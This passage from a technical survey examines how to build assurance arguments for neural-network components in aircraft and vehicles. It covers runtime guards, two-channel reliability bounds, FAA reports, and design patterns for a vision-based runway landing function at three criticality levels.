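A defeater is a reason why a claim may not be justified. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the guard missed an error. An undercutting defeater, such as evidence that the tests were unrepresentative, weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues developed their lists partly in workshops with British defence staff and outside experts.

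Shared sensors are a serious threat to the taxiing argument. Suppose the network and the guard use the same satellite receiver, and the position it reports is several metres wrong. The network may steer towards the edge while the guard measures a safe distance. The templates suggest giving the guard a different type of input, running it on a separate computer, or justifying some dependence and allowing for it in the calculation. A separate computer would not correct the position error. Allowing for dependence would help only if the dependence were very small. If one dangerous command in 1,000 coincided with a matching position error, the guard would miss at least 20 times as many dangerous commands as its claim permits.

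The guard's requirements may also be incomplete, since a distance limit does not prevent a smooth turn onto the wrong taxiway. The top claim would still be true, but the aircraft might be heading for an active runway. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining the operating limits precisely, testing them and restricting operations where necessary. Here the designer also needs a separate claim about the route, supported by a guard that compares the aircraft's position with its taxi clearance. A tiny change in the input can also make a network's output jump, which is a sign of unreliability. A guard that checks only whether the output is within the permitted range will not detect a jump inside that range.

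Recovery can fail because the guard takes too long or because the brakes cannot stop the aircraft on ice. The templates recommend simpler checks for a slow guard and an alert when it has trouble meeting its deadlines. To handle ice, the designer has to make the system brake earlier or exclude icy taxiways from the domain. Bloomfield and colleagues do not develop the recovery claim further, because engineers can assure conventional recovery software by established methods. The designer still needs evidence that the recovery action physically works.

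Other defeaters in the templates also apply to this example:

| Defeater | Reply in the templates | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An overcautious guard creates danger by stopping the aircraft | Simulate the wider system and balance false alarms against misses | Real traffic may respond differently |
| The tests did not cover the whole permitted region | Test more | The region may omit relevant conditions |
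| The guard missed an error | Improve it or test its limits further | Its measured miss rate may now be too high |
| A faulty data link sends conflicting values to different components | Model such faults explicitly and design for them | The fault model may be incomplete |
| A learned guard is too complex to verify | Use a verifiable algorithm, or claim a failure rate instead of correctness | Testing may not support a low enough rate |
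| The network or its surroundings change | Reassess the guard as part of managing the change | Nobody may notice a gradual change |

Some defeaters of the argument for the learned sensor have no adequate reply yet. The templates include recommendations for further research on how to infer a sensor's reliability and how to combine different performance measures. Until that research is done, designers should allow for a large error in the network's claimed failure rate. If the network in the example issues ten times as many dangerous commands as claimed, the aircraft leaves the taxiway ten times as often as expected.

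### When the second channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way to combine two channels without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a network detects No Entry signs, and a separate program brakes whenever satellite navigation places the aircraft at the boundary of a restricted area. Either channel can stop the aircraft. The network fails on one in 1,000 approaches to a restricted area. The program is so simple that an assessor is 99% sure it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service.

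Both channels can fail together only if the program is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails) × P(program is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect program fails on every demand that defeats the network. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the program contains a fault does not depend on which demand comes next. Once the assessor knows the network's failure rate, learning that the program is imperfect does not change the chance that the network fails on the next demand. Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect channels may not be valid, because a demand that is hard for one may also be hard for the other.

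The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself.
- The program is perfect with respect to the real safety requirement. A flawless implementation of an incomplete rule does not qualify.
- The network's failure rate applies to the demands it will meet in service.
- Designers account separately for hardware breakdowns, shared inputs and faults in the connection between the channels.
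- The assessor's doubts about the two numbers are unrelated, or the calculation allows for the connection.

The last assumption can change the answer considerably. Suppose there is a 1% chance that developers misunderstood which areas are restricted, and that both probabilities are then one in ten. The average probability of joint failure becomes

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

which is 11 times higher. Littlewood and Rushby show how to obtain a cautious bound from three estimates instead of two, so that an assessor can allow for such shared doubts.

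The bound does not help when both channels are learned. Developers expect a large perception network to make some errors, so the probability that the second network is imperfect is close to 1 and the bound is little better than the first network's failure rate. Passing many tests may show that the second network rarely fails, but not that it never will. Designers must instead measure how often both networks fail together or justify a claim that their failures are independent.

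Even with this result, the highest targets remain hard to meet. If the network fails once in 1,000 demands, a joint failure rate of one in a billion requires that the chance of the program being imperfect be at most one in a million. It is hard to see how proof or review could justify so little doubt, since the requirement itself might be wrong.

### Guarding the network or checking its picture of the world

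In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for placing as little trust as possible in learned components. They hold that very high confidence requires both testing and a thorough understanding of how a system works, and they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They therefore conclude that confidence should come mainly from guards and diverse backups around the network.

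They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the network itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. Designers can combine the two by deciding how much assurance credit to give the network. Engineers have used a similar approach for commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

A self-driving car's guard may itself need machine learning to perceive other vehicles, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose defence in depth. The first guard could use some learned perception, a simpler or different guard could check it, and the last layer would be conventional. They also suggest dividing the operational design domain into smaller domains, which they call micro-ODDs.

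The strongest premise in this argument is that nobody can understand a learned component well enough. This is convincing for large perception networks but less so for small networks with a complete reference, such as the collision-avoidance networks that Damour and colleagues verified region by region. A guard that watches only one component may also miss unexpected interactions between components that are each working correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious accidents come from such interactions.

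*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) focuses on the vehicle's model of the world, its internal record of where it is and what surrounds it. If the model is accurate, a conventional guard can check whether each action is safe. The assurance argument then has to show that the actions are safe given the model and that the model matches the world. Designers can often prove the first claim, so the second becomes the main problem.

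Software checks the model by using it to predict what the sensors should report next. Small differences between the prediction and the readings confirm the model and lead to small updates. Large differences mean a sensor is wrong or something unexpected has happened, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how the pattern of differences can help to identify the cause. If only the forward cameras' readings differ from the prediction, sunlight may be dazzling them. If most sensors' readings differ, the world has probably changed and the model needs revising. When the sensors cannot distinguish a bicycle from a pedestrian, the software can keep both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for either.

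Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 90%, a majority vote reaches 99.1%. Recall is the share of real objects that a sensor finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The calculation excludes errors that the sensors share. An object that all five sensors miss causes no surprise, because the model predicts an empty road and every sensor reports one. Model-centred assurance therefore handles inconsistent errors, such as many of those caused by rain, better than errors caused by an object type that is missing from all the training data.

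### The FAA research reports of 2026

The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which covers how an aircraft responds to failures and other unexpected events. It recommends new standards and certification processes, better ways to manage the uncertainty of learned models, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. These recommendations support developing monitored designs, but do not make them an accepted means of certification.

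A second FAA-sponsored report, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, is an attempt to build an argument at the highest assurance level. The system is hypothetical, and the report does not represent FAA policy. After landing, three cameras feed three perception units, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline. A flight management system uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

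The argument has to establish three overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit:

- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what the system should do.
- Correctness: the implementation follows that definition in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

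Innocuity is difficult to show because engineers cannot tell which parts of a network the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead require designers to identify every failure condition of the learned component and protect against it, either within the component or in the system that receives its output. They also require separate data for development and final qualification, so that neither activity influences the other.

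The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, to catch errors that a network cannot detect in its own output. As written, this requirement does not cover the case where two networks agree on a wrong position. In the test data, the network's mean squared error was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. Darkness would affect all three cameras, so a shared error is a realistic concern.

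Announcing a failure does not make the aircraft safe either. Paul and colleagues also rate loss of steering as catastrophic, and one of their scenarios has no human to take over, so the design would need a fallback. They describe the three channels as a simple illustration of how another component can catch a network's errors, so the example shows how to organise a level A argument but does not complete one.

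They leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability, how to test whether data represent complex operating conditions, and how to detect the network's failures in service. Without a credible failure probability, an assessor cannot complete the taxiing argument or calculate the bound for a possibly perfect second channel.

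## Choosing a pattern for one landing function at three criticality levels

How much an aircraft maker has to prove in an assurance argument depends on what the aircraft does with a neural network's output. Suppose a network locates the four corners of a runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. The aircraft could use that position in three ways.

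| Use | Assumed level | Target for misleading guidance, per flight hour | What happens if guidance stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway outline on an advisory display | D | 10⁻³ | The pilot looks out of the window |
| Guidance that a pilot follows, with other instruments available | C | 10⁻⁵ | The pilot changes to the other instruments |
| Automatic landing with no other guidance | A | 10⁻⁹ | The aircraft has no safe way to land |

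These levels are assumptions. In a real project, a functional hazard assessment would set them, and it might reach different ones.

The calculations below use three invented inputs: each flight hour includes one landing, tests have shown that the network gives misleading guidance in at most one landing in 1,000, and it gives no guidance in one landing in 100. Guidance is misleading if a wrong position lasts long enough to take the aircraft off course. Tracking software can compensate for an error in a single image, so the rate of misleading guidance can be far lower than the error rate per image. One landing in 1,000 is still optimistic, since the detector in the 2026 evaluation of landing monitors was wrong on a fifth of its images.

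### The advisory display

The worst failure is an outline in the wrong place, perhaps around a taxiway. The pilot can see the real runway, so the effect is minor. The system can safely stop because a blank display leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system.

A single channel is enough, with the network and its surrounding software at level D. The assumed error rate just meets the target. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 representative landings without misleading guidance, or 300 days for a test aircraft that flies ten approaches a day.

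A backup would only repeat what the pilot can already see. A second network would add development work without lowering the level, because D is the lowest level with any safety effect. A simple monitor that blanks the display outside the normal approach path may be worth adding to keep the pilot's trust, but the design does not need it to meet level D.

The evidence consists mainly of requirements, data records and tests. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) gives a hypothetical level D example. A network finds the receiving aircraft in images from a tanker's refuelling cameras. Of these images, 30% must show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither. The images must be split equally among four lighting conditions, and no image may appear in more than one dataset. Real images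 do not cover all these conditions, so synthetic ones are added. A landing display needs similar rules for runways, weather, light and distance, and its data must include images with no runway.

The performance requirement is a minimum average precision on the test images. The landing display also needs a limit on misleading landings, because an average over images does not show whether the errors cluster in a few approaches.

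The minor rating depends on pilots being able to see the runway, so the design would fail if they used the display when they could not. An operator who allowed the display to guide approaches in fog would make the function more critical while leaving it unprotected.

Gaps in the data are another danger. In a joint report, EASA and the company Daedalean call incomplete specification of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in machine learning. In their example, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images included a helicopter with a cone-shaped part under its rotor.

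### Guidance with other instruments available

The worst failure here is that the pilot follows a plausible but wrong path. The landing function can safely stop only while the aircraft is high enough for the pilot to change instruments. At 65 m/s on a normal three-degree approach, the aircraft descends 3.4 metres per second, so a pilot who takes three seconds to react loses about 10 metres of height. The designer should therefore set a minimum height, such as 60 metres, below which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing.

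Since the network alone misleads the pilot in up to one landing in 1,000, a monitor has to catch at least 99% of those cases to meet the target. Several alternatives look possible at first:

- **Single channel.** Developers would need 300,000 landings without misleading guidance. A hundred airliners that each land five times a day could record that many in 600 days while the network runs in shadow mode. But the network would also have to satisfy level C's objectives for traceability and test coverage by itself, and nobody has shown how to do that.
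- **Value overriding.** No position is safe to substitute, because an error to either side takes the aircraft off the runway.
- **Box enlargement.** A larger box is more likely to contain the runway, but it does not make the calculated position more accurate.
- **Input partitioning.** Camera images have no reference table against which to verify the network.

A pair of networks is a more serious candidate. For their level C sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues had different people train the two networks on images from different flight simulators. Their comparator accepts two boxes with an intersection over union of at least 0.32, a threshold they chose to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size can therefore be offset sideways by about half their width and still agree. For boxes around the near end of a runway 45 metres wide, that offset is about 23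 metres, enough to put the aircraft off the edge. A stricter threshold would interrupt the guidance more often. Dmitriev and colleagues also give no rate of joint errors, which this design needs.

The geometric check by Valentin and colleagues is another candidate. With eight corner coordinates and six unknowns, it has two degrees of freedom. If the network's uncertainty estimates are right, the probability that a healthy image exceeds the rejection threshold t is

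P(false alarm) = e^(−t/2).

At 30 images per second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 images. To limit false alarms to one in 100 approaches, the designer needs a false alarm probability of one in 360,000 per image, which gives t = 25.6. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its estimated standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, the false alarm rate rises to about one in every two approaches.

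Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that the check becomes weaker as the corner errors become more closely related. Their tests started from images already cropped around the runway, but in service another function would have to find the runway first, and its errors would add to the total. The check is useful as an extra layer but unsuitable as the only monitor.

The better choice is a conventional monitor that compares the camera position with one from a satellite receiver. Suppose the sideways errors of the camera and satellite positions are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 1.5 metres. Their difference then has a standard deviation of

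√(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 metres.

If the monitor rejects differences above 10 metres, it accepts a network error of 15 metres about three times in 1,000, and larger errors less often. If errors below 15 metres are harmless, the rate of misleading guidance is at most

10⁻³ × 0.003 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per landing,

which meets the target. The monitor would also reject the position if the network had found a parallel runway.

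The network, monitor and tracking software can all be at level C, so the design does not rely on a reduction that EASA might refuse. The designer needs the following evidence:

- learning-assurance records for the network, and at least 3,000 representative landings to support its assumed error rate
- measurements of the satellite receiver's accuracy near the ground, including the largest errors
- a survey of every runway in the database
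- tests of the monitor with deliberate position errors, and simulator trials in which pilots lose the guidance at the minimum height

This design works only if the pilot's check and the monitor are independent. The assumed major rating depends on the pilot being able to notice wrong guidance on other instruments. If those instruments use the same satellite receiver as the monitor, one fault can defeat both. The pilot therefore needs a separate source, such as an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft by radio signals from the ground. According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2019), only a limited number of runways have one. On runways without one, the analyst might have to rate the failure as hazardous, which would make the function level B and require a different design.

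The regulator could also refuse to accept a monitor as justification for not meeting the level C objectives that the network cannot meet. Dmitriev and colleagues used a pair of networks as that justification.

### Automatic landing with no other guidance

A wrong position estimate reported with high confidence close to the ground could destroy the aircraft. Losing the guidance is also dangerous because, although the aircraft can climb away, it eventually has to land. The designer therefore needs to protect against both failures.

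| Option | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Single channel | EASA does not accept a learned component at level A, and the test would take three billion landings |
| Monitors that examine the image or the network | They must catch 999,999 of every million dangerous errors, but the combination in the 2026 evaluation caught about half of all errors |
| Geometric check | Consistent errors in the corners pass |
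| Two or three networks with a comparator or voter | Their joint errors can cause the accident without an error in a level A member |
| Backup without a monitor | The network would have to detect its own errors |
| Run-time assurance with a climb as the fallback | The climb avoids the ground for now but does not land the aircraft |

Run-time assurance comes closest, with the monitor, switch and fallback at level A and the network at level C. The monitor needs independent information about where the runway is to reject a wrong position, and the fallback needs the same information at level A to land the aircraft. A fallback with that information could perform every landing, so the network would be unnecessary.

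If the network gives no guidance in one landing in 100, the fallback may fail at most once in ten million attempts, so it would itself have to be a highly reliable automatic landing system. Retrying the network does not help if the cause is fog covering the whole airport.

Suppose the designer allows other guidance and adds the satellite monitor from the level C design. The rate of misleading guidance is still 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,000 times the target. Lowering the monitor's limit from 10 metres to 5 reduces the calculated rate to about 10⁻¹¹, but the monitor then wrongly rejects about one healthy position in 180. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution out to more than five standard deviations, which is very hard to confirm. If a matching satellite error coincided with even two in a million of the network's errors, the design would miss its target.

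To complete the case, the designer would need evidence that the monitor misses at most one in a million dangerous errors, that the fallback meets its own limit, and that neither shares a cause of failure with the network. A regulator would also have to accept a level C network in a level A function.

No pattern in the catalogue supports this use on current evidence. The designer should change the requirement instead. A conventional level A system could land the aircraft while the network compares its own position estimate with that system's and warns if they disagree. This may detect interference with radio or satellite signals, but it does not make automatic landing possible at airports where the conventional system cannot work.

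### Published vision-based landing systems

Several developers want aircraft to land autonomously at those airports. Airbus fitted an airliner with cameras and computers for its Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff and Landing project. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, explains that autonomous landing cannot depend on airport navigation equipment if it is to work almost anywhere. Acubed also considers traditional computer vision too brittle in unconstrained surroundings. If that is right, designers cannot easily obtain the missing level A channel by writing conventional software for the same camera.

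The most detailed public design comes from a joint project of Daedalean and the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a network that extracts the runway from an image, an out-of-distribution detector, and conventional software that calculates, filters and tracks the position. The paper covers both pilot assistance and full autonomy. Its safety assessment includes fault trees for lost guidance and for wrong guidance, both without any indication to the crew.

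The team flew eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021 and reports that the system performed well and that the team understood the failure cases. The flights show that the arrangement works in the air, but they are too few to support a level A failure rate. Even eighteen perfect approaches would support only a claim that fewer than about 15% go wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their safety analysis as limited in scope but say it contains all the elements of a complete assessment.

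Other designs keep conventional guidance. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a notional architecture in which a learned detector finds the runway and conventional software tracks its corners. Their output supplements satellite and ILS guidance, and separate low-level flight controls keep the aircraft flying safely. This architecture is closer to the level C design than to automatic landing with vision alone.

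Researchers have also tried to make the network itself more reliable. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023), Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the camera's geometry to design networks with provable limits on the error in the aircraft's estimated position. They tested the method on data from event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness. Such a limit could remove the need to estimate some errors by testing, but designers would still have to show that real images fit the geometric model in rain, glare and fog.

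*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that testing on separate images cannot be enough for an assurance case. It proposes monitoring the features the network calculates between the image and its output, which could reveal errors that are invisible in the final position. However, the monitor would depend on the network's internal values, so it could hardly qualify as the independent level A member.

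### The same problem in a vehicle that can stop

Suppose a driverless shuttle uses a similar network to find its lane on a slow private road. A wrong position could kill a pedestrian, so assume the function is rated ASIL D. A conventional laser scanner detects solid objects and the edges of the road, and applies the brakes if the shuttle gets too close to either.

If the network gives no position on one trip in 100, the shuttle stops and waits for help. The brakes have to work for a few seconds and do not need the lane's position. If the scanner and brakes meet the safety requirement by themselves, the network can be developed to QM. The aircraft's fallback, by contrast, has to complete the network's whole task.

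Whether a system has a safe state can matter as much as its criticality level. The version of the sign classifier that guides an autonomous aircraft, which Dmitriev and colleagues left to future work, could be as critical as automatic landing. But a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, so a monitor and brakes may be enough. Being able to stop doesn't help where stopping is dangerous, such as on an active runway, a level crossing or a fast road.

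### The complete catalogue compared

The letters in the table show the support for each entry:

- **r**: a rule or standard in force permits or requires it
- **s**: engineers have demonstrated it in a system or experiment
- **e**: experts argue for it, or it follows from their reasoning
- **u**: it has no published support

The levels are DALs for a function that contains a learned component. SafeDSE's SIL ranges are omitted because SILs do not convert into DALs. Entries above level C assume a network at level C, independent protective parts at the required level, and a regulator that accepts the arrangement. For these entries, **r** means only that ARP4754A's allocation rules permit the level. Any pattern listed at D could also be used at C if the network met level C by itself, but that assumption is unsupported for perception.

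| Pattern | Failure addressed | Levels alone | Levels in combination | Main cost | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None (e) | D (e) | Depends on the added pattern (e) | Testing (e) | Statistical tests (e) |
| Active monitor | Erroneous output (s) | A for simple limits if stopping is safe (r); D for most perception (e) | A with a fallback, for simple limits (r) | False alarms (s) | Proof of the rule and measured coverage (e) |
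| Backup | Loss of function (e) | D (e) | A with a monitor, for simple limits (r) | A second function (e) | Takeover tests (e) |
| Monitor with backup | Erroneous output and loss of function (e) | A for simple limits (r); A for perception (u) | A for perception with an independent level A sensor channel (e) | Monitor and second function (e) | Measured coverage and takeover tests (e) |
| Run-time assurance | Unsafe behaviour (s) | A for control (r); A for perception (u) | A for perception with an independent level A sensor channel (e) | Early or unnecessary switching (s) | Proof that the fallback can recover (s) |
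| Value overriding | Values with high reported uncertainty (s) | D (e) | A inside a wrapper that ignores the reported uncertainty (e) | Wider margins (s) | Measured accuracy of the uncertainty (e) |
| Box enlargement | Misplaced boxes (s) | D (e) | A with independent protection against missed objects (e) | Blocked free space (e) | Proof, if the overlap stays high enough (s) |
| Command filter | Unsafe commands (s) | A for limits that a rule can express (r) | A with a fallback (r) | Restricted control (s) | Proof for a model of the vehicle (s) |
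| Resource partitioning | Spread of faults (r) | No protection against a wrong output (e) | A, by separating functions at different levels (r) | Reserved computing time (e) | Memory analysis and timing tests (r) |
| Input partitioning | Errors in known weak regions (s) | D (e) | A inside run-time assurance (e) | Selector and reference at the full level (e) | Proof against a reference (s) |
| Two-channel comparison | Error in one channel (s) | B with two networks (r); A with a conventional level A channel if stopping is safe (r) | A with a conventional level A channel and a fallback (r) | Stops after disagreement (e) | Measured joint errors (s) |
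| Majority voting | Errors in a minority of channels (s) | B with networks (r) | A if the networks cannot outvote a level A channel (r) | Three or more channels (e) | Measured joint errors (s) |
| Dissimilar designs | Some common-cause failures (s) | None without a comparator, voter or switch (e) | B or A, depending on the added pattern (r) | Separate development (e) | Argument for independence (e) |
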